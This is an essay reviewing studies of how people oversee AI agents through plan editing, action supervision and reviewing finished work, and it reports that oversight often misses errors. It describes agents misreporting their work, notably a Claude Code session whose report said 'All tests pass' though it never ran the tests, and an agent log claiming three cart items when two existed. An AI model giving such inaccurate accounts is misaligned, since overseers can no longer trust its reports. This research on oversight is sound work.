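*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed the work of 248 people who each used an AI agent for six tasks: making two currency transactions, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The researchers recruited participants online and paid them a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced with newer models, and worked in a simulated environment, so its transactions involved no real money.

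The model first wrote a numbered plan with main steps and sub-steps. It then turned each main step into a single action, such as a call to a banking function. Gaole He and colleagues varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could supervise the actions, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

People allowed to edit the plan could change the text of a step, add a step, delete a step along with everything under it, or split one step into two. They could also open a list of the actions available to the agent. People who supervised the actions saw each one before it ran. They could approve it, send written feedback to get a new proposal, or choose the action and fill in its details themselves.

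The plans for the alarms, flights and trip were correct, while the plans for the currency transactions, credit card and TV repair each contained a flaw.

### Two transactions in one step

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. In outline, the agent's plan was:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions.
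   - 2.1 Buy euros.
   - 2.2 Sell US dollars.

The agent could perform only one action per main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. The user could fix the plan by splitting step 2 at "Sell US dollars", which made the sale a third main step with its own action.

All 127 people who couldn't edit the plan got the wrong result. About half of them supervised the actions, but supervising didn't let them add the missing sale. Of the 121 people who could edit the plan, about 14 got both transactions.

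The plan included both transactions from the request, so comparing the two would not have revealed the flaw. To notice it, users had to remember from the tutorial that each main step meant one action. The plan therefore failed the first working test, because it did not match what the system would do. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user is still editing. If users had seen only "buy 10,000 euros" beside step 2, more of them would probably have noticed that the sale was missing.

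### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, whereas nobody did in early tests of Gemini's Deep Research. But participants in the experiment were taught how to edit and were paid for good plans, so the result doesn't show how many people would edit plans in everyday use.

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and all necessary details. Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other, but it lowered the ratings of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing did the most harm on the alarm task, where it reduced the share of correct results from 95 to 75 per cent among people who didn't supervise the actions and from 89 to 82 per cent among those who did.

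He and colleagues don't establish why people damaged good plans, but the editing tools may be part of the reason. People deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added (183) and split (126) steps combined, and some found the plans too detailed. The sub-steps contained details the agent needed, such as the new time for Thursday's alarm, so users who removed them as clutter made the plan worse. Participants also asked for an undo button.

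The right correction to the TV repair plan was to delete its last step. That step, notifying the user, didn't match any available action, and in the researchers' sample run the agent submitted the repair request twice. But editing lowered the average quality of this plan too, from 3.0 to 2.7 and 2.9. The actual declines may be slightly larger, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans out of six.

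The experiment probably understates the value of editing. Half of the plans already had the top score, so editing could only make them worse. Participants also had no private knowledge about the tasks. A developer who knows that the accountants need old orders can improve a plan that looks perfect to everyone else, but an experiment with one correct answer per task can't measure that benefit.

The table gives each group's averages over all six tasks.

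| | Plan quality (1–5) | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No involvement | 3.8 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Supervised the actions | 3.8 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Edited the plan | 3.6 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Did both | 3.7 | 0.50 | 56% |

The difference between 54 and 56 per cent is not statistically significant. The researchers chose the sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed a small benefit. When they excluded the plans that editing had made worse, the group that did both reached 58 per cent, but real users can't exclude those plans.

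### Trust in plausible plans

Calibrated trust means trusting an output when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. To measure it, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a lower-rated one, and 0 otherwise.

Scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the correct plans but only from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed ones. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would be right about three and score 0.50. The group averages matched that score whether or not people could edit.

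The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people were asked about the outcome but their answers were scored against the plan. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet 78 per cent of the fully automatic runs ended correctly, so people who trusted it made a fairly good prediction and still scored 0. The currency plan is a cleaner test because it always failed without editing. Between 80 and 89 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it still trusted it.

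Higher stakes didn't keep people from accepting flawed plans either. A pilot group had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the others. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple clearly needed another look.

### Supervising each action

Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but when the agent had to choose between routes, it usually picked one that conflicted with the request. Only 6 per cent of the fully automatic runs produced the right trip, compared with 23 per cent when people supervised the actions. Supervision can catch this kind of mistake because it happens while the agent is carrying out the plan. But most supervised runs still failed, even though the user could have corrected the route before the agent booked the hotels.

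Of the 124 people who supervised, 114 changed at least one action. In total, they specified an action by hand 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times. But on most tasks, their corrections didn't lead to significantly better results.

Editing plans also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising actions raised effort. People who edited were less confident in the plan, and people who supervised were less confident in the execution. Some doubt would have been useful, but theirs didn't make them better at judging whether the plan or execution was correct.

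### Which results depend on the old model

Even with a top-rated plan, GPT-3.5-turbo failed in about a third of runs, nearly always because it filled in a detail incorrectly or couldn't produce a valid action. Newer models are much better at calling tools, so the 54 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how a current product would perform. The gain from 6 to 23 per cent is also weak evidence, because it depended on how often this agent picked the wrong route.

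The currency flaw depended on the software around the model. In a modern coding agent, one line of a plan may lead to dozens of tool calls, so the agent wouldn't have to stop after buying the euros. Users in the experiment also couldn't change the plan once the actions had begun, although several current products allow this.

Users' trust in flawed plans is more likely to persist, because it depends on how people read. A well-organised plan that covers the request looks right, and better models will presumably write even more convincing plans, including when the plans are wrong. Better models should also produce fewer flawed plans, so users will see fewer errors but may be less prepared for them. More recent experiments, some with much stronger models, let us check part of this.

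### Magentic-UI and Cocoa

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser, runs code and works with files. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time, and must approve irreversible actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people find the agent's errors. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

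In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. Users and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. One person who ordered pizza read in the agent's log that three items were in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

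Editing the plan could hardly have prevented these errors, since nobody knew beforehand that the agent wouldn't find the child's price. To catch them, users had to notice the estimate in a long record of actions, but many participants looked mainly at the final answer.

The second study tested three shorter displays of a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The researchers made the displays by hand from runs with GPT-4o. People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process seemed reasonable, and one trusted a result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

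In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist, summary and full record in one display and compared it with a version of the original. Twelve new participants judged answers from GPT-5 runs, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73 per cent of answers correctly with the old display and 77 per cent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

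With the new display, people who caught an error did so faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who missed one were more confident, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed to this, because it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the agent was mistaken.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Still, the study shows that people can miss nearly half of a fairly recent model's errors even when they know that checking is their only job and have about five minutes per answer.

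*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document that a scientist and an agent share, and they can alternate between planning and carrying out steps. The document shows who is responsible for each step. For example, the agent could search for papers, and the researcher could then choose the relevant ones and revise the remaining steps. This removes one weakness of the experiment by He and colleagues, in which the plan was fixed once the work began. But users still need to check the output. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction.

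Some experiments replace the person with a program that simulates a user's responses to the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the benchmark Collaborative Gym, in which collaboration improved results with both simulated and real users. Experiments with simulated users can show whether an agent makes good use of a correction, but not whether a distracted person would have noticed that one was needed.

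In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents live on web pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or defaults that work against the user. Supervision helped somewhat, mainly because people often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent and paid less attention to the rest of the page, so they could miss a manipulative design that they might have noticed while shopping alone.

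### Checking finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people review an agent's work after it has finished. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two, it contained a silent defect, one that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

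Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. This rate is not directly comparable with the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, because the tasks were too different and these participants had minutes to examine a short function. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

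The researchers then traced where the checking went wrong. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, although that sounds like a thorough check. The user had to try a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero, or find the mistake by reading the code.

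In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required automatic checks. In 40, they examined something related to the task's particular risks, and in 35 they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more in other ways. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came from checks that weren't aimed at the likely errors. In five cases, people had the evidence but misread it.

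A product that logs how much users do would record activity in nearly every case, including most of the failures. Successful reviewers spent a larger share of their time not typing than unsuccessful ones (62 per cent compared with 43), presumably because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents wasn't associated with better results, so getting used to the product may not be enough to make someone good at reviewing its work.

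People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the effect could be much smaller than it looks. The result fits what Salerno and colleagues heard from software practitioners, who said they watch an agent less closely as their confidence in it grows. In their survey, 30.8 per cent reported reviewing changes step by step.

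The researchers planted the defects themselves, so the results depend on which defects they chose, not on the error rate of a particular model. Participants fixed between 8 and 75 per cent of them depending on the task, so the detection rate for a real product could be well above or below 39 per cent.

People also improved during the experiment, fixing 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They checked about equally often in both rounds but recognised the defects more often in the second. People can therefore get better at reviewing, although users of real products rarely get such prompt feedback on what they missed.

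Over months of use, the trend could reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and sessions with six short tasks can't test it. Among other remedies, the paper suggests having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

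### Plans and reports from real sessions

After approving a plan, a user often comes back to a short report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans and reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, mostly from Claude Code. It examined only the agents' behaviour, with no human participants.

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents dropped 27.7 per cent of the planned steps on average. Dropping steps didn't predict whether the developer later changed the code, which supports the view that departing from a plan isn't a fault in itself. Like the SWE-agent scores, the comparison uses only types of action, in this case six, including reading, writing and running commands.

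The final reports covered about one action in eleven. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report contained about four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" in its report, although it had only searched through the test files and never run them.

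Suppose a developer adds "run the tests" to a plan and later reads that all tests passed. The report matches the edit, but the developer can tell only from the log whether the edit had any effect. Someone who has just approved the plan also expects to see those steps in the report, so they are less likely to suspect that the report and the log differ.

### Why satisfaction can't measure control

Older experiments suggest that a very small amount of influence is enough to make people feel in control, so users who tell a company they feel in control may have little influence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people forecast students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and how much they could adjust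 them made little difference. Being able to make changes also left them more satisfied with the process.

If an algorithm forecasts better than a person, letting the person make small adjustments may be worth some lost accuracy if it gets them to use the algorithm. He and colleagues cite this research to explain why a sense of control could make people willing to work with an imperfect agent, which is a different outcome from being able to correct the agent.

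In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave participants a social media feed with controls that either worked or behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

A measure of control has to distinguish a working control from a dummy, and satisfaction did not do so in that experiment. Users have difficulty checking whether a feed's settings work because they don't know what they would have seen otherwise. The effect of deleting a topic from a research plan is hard to check for the same reason.

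Magentic-UI shows the same gap between satisfaction and correct results. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports that participants valued planning with the agent, partly because plans can be subjective, and one called it their favourite part of the interface. Several found that the agent followed plans faithfully. These comments seem to come from the same sessions as the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The participants may have been right about the plans, since an agent can follow a plan faithfully and still produce a wrong result.

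Letting users set the rules themselves doesn't guarantee better protection. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve each action. The rule-setting group answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once writing the rules was counted.

Users can also feel they have less control than they do. For *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed developers who felt they had little control over how an agent worked, even though their tools let them set constraints in advance. One reason was that they relied mainly on prompts and made little use of custom instructions, which the more experienced developers considered important for the quality of the result.
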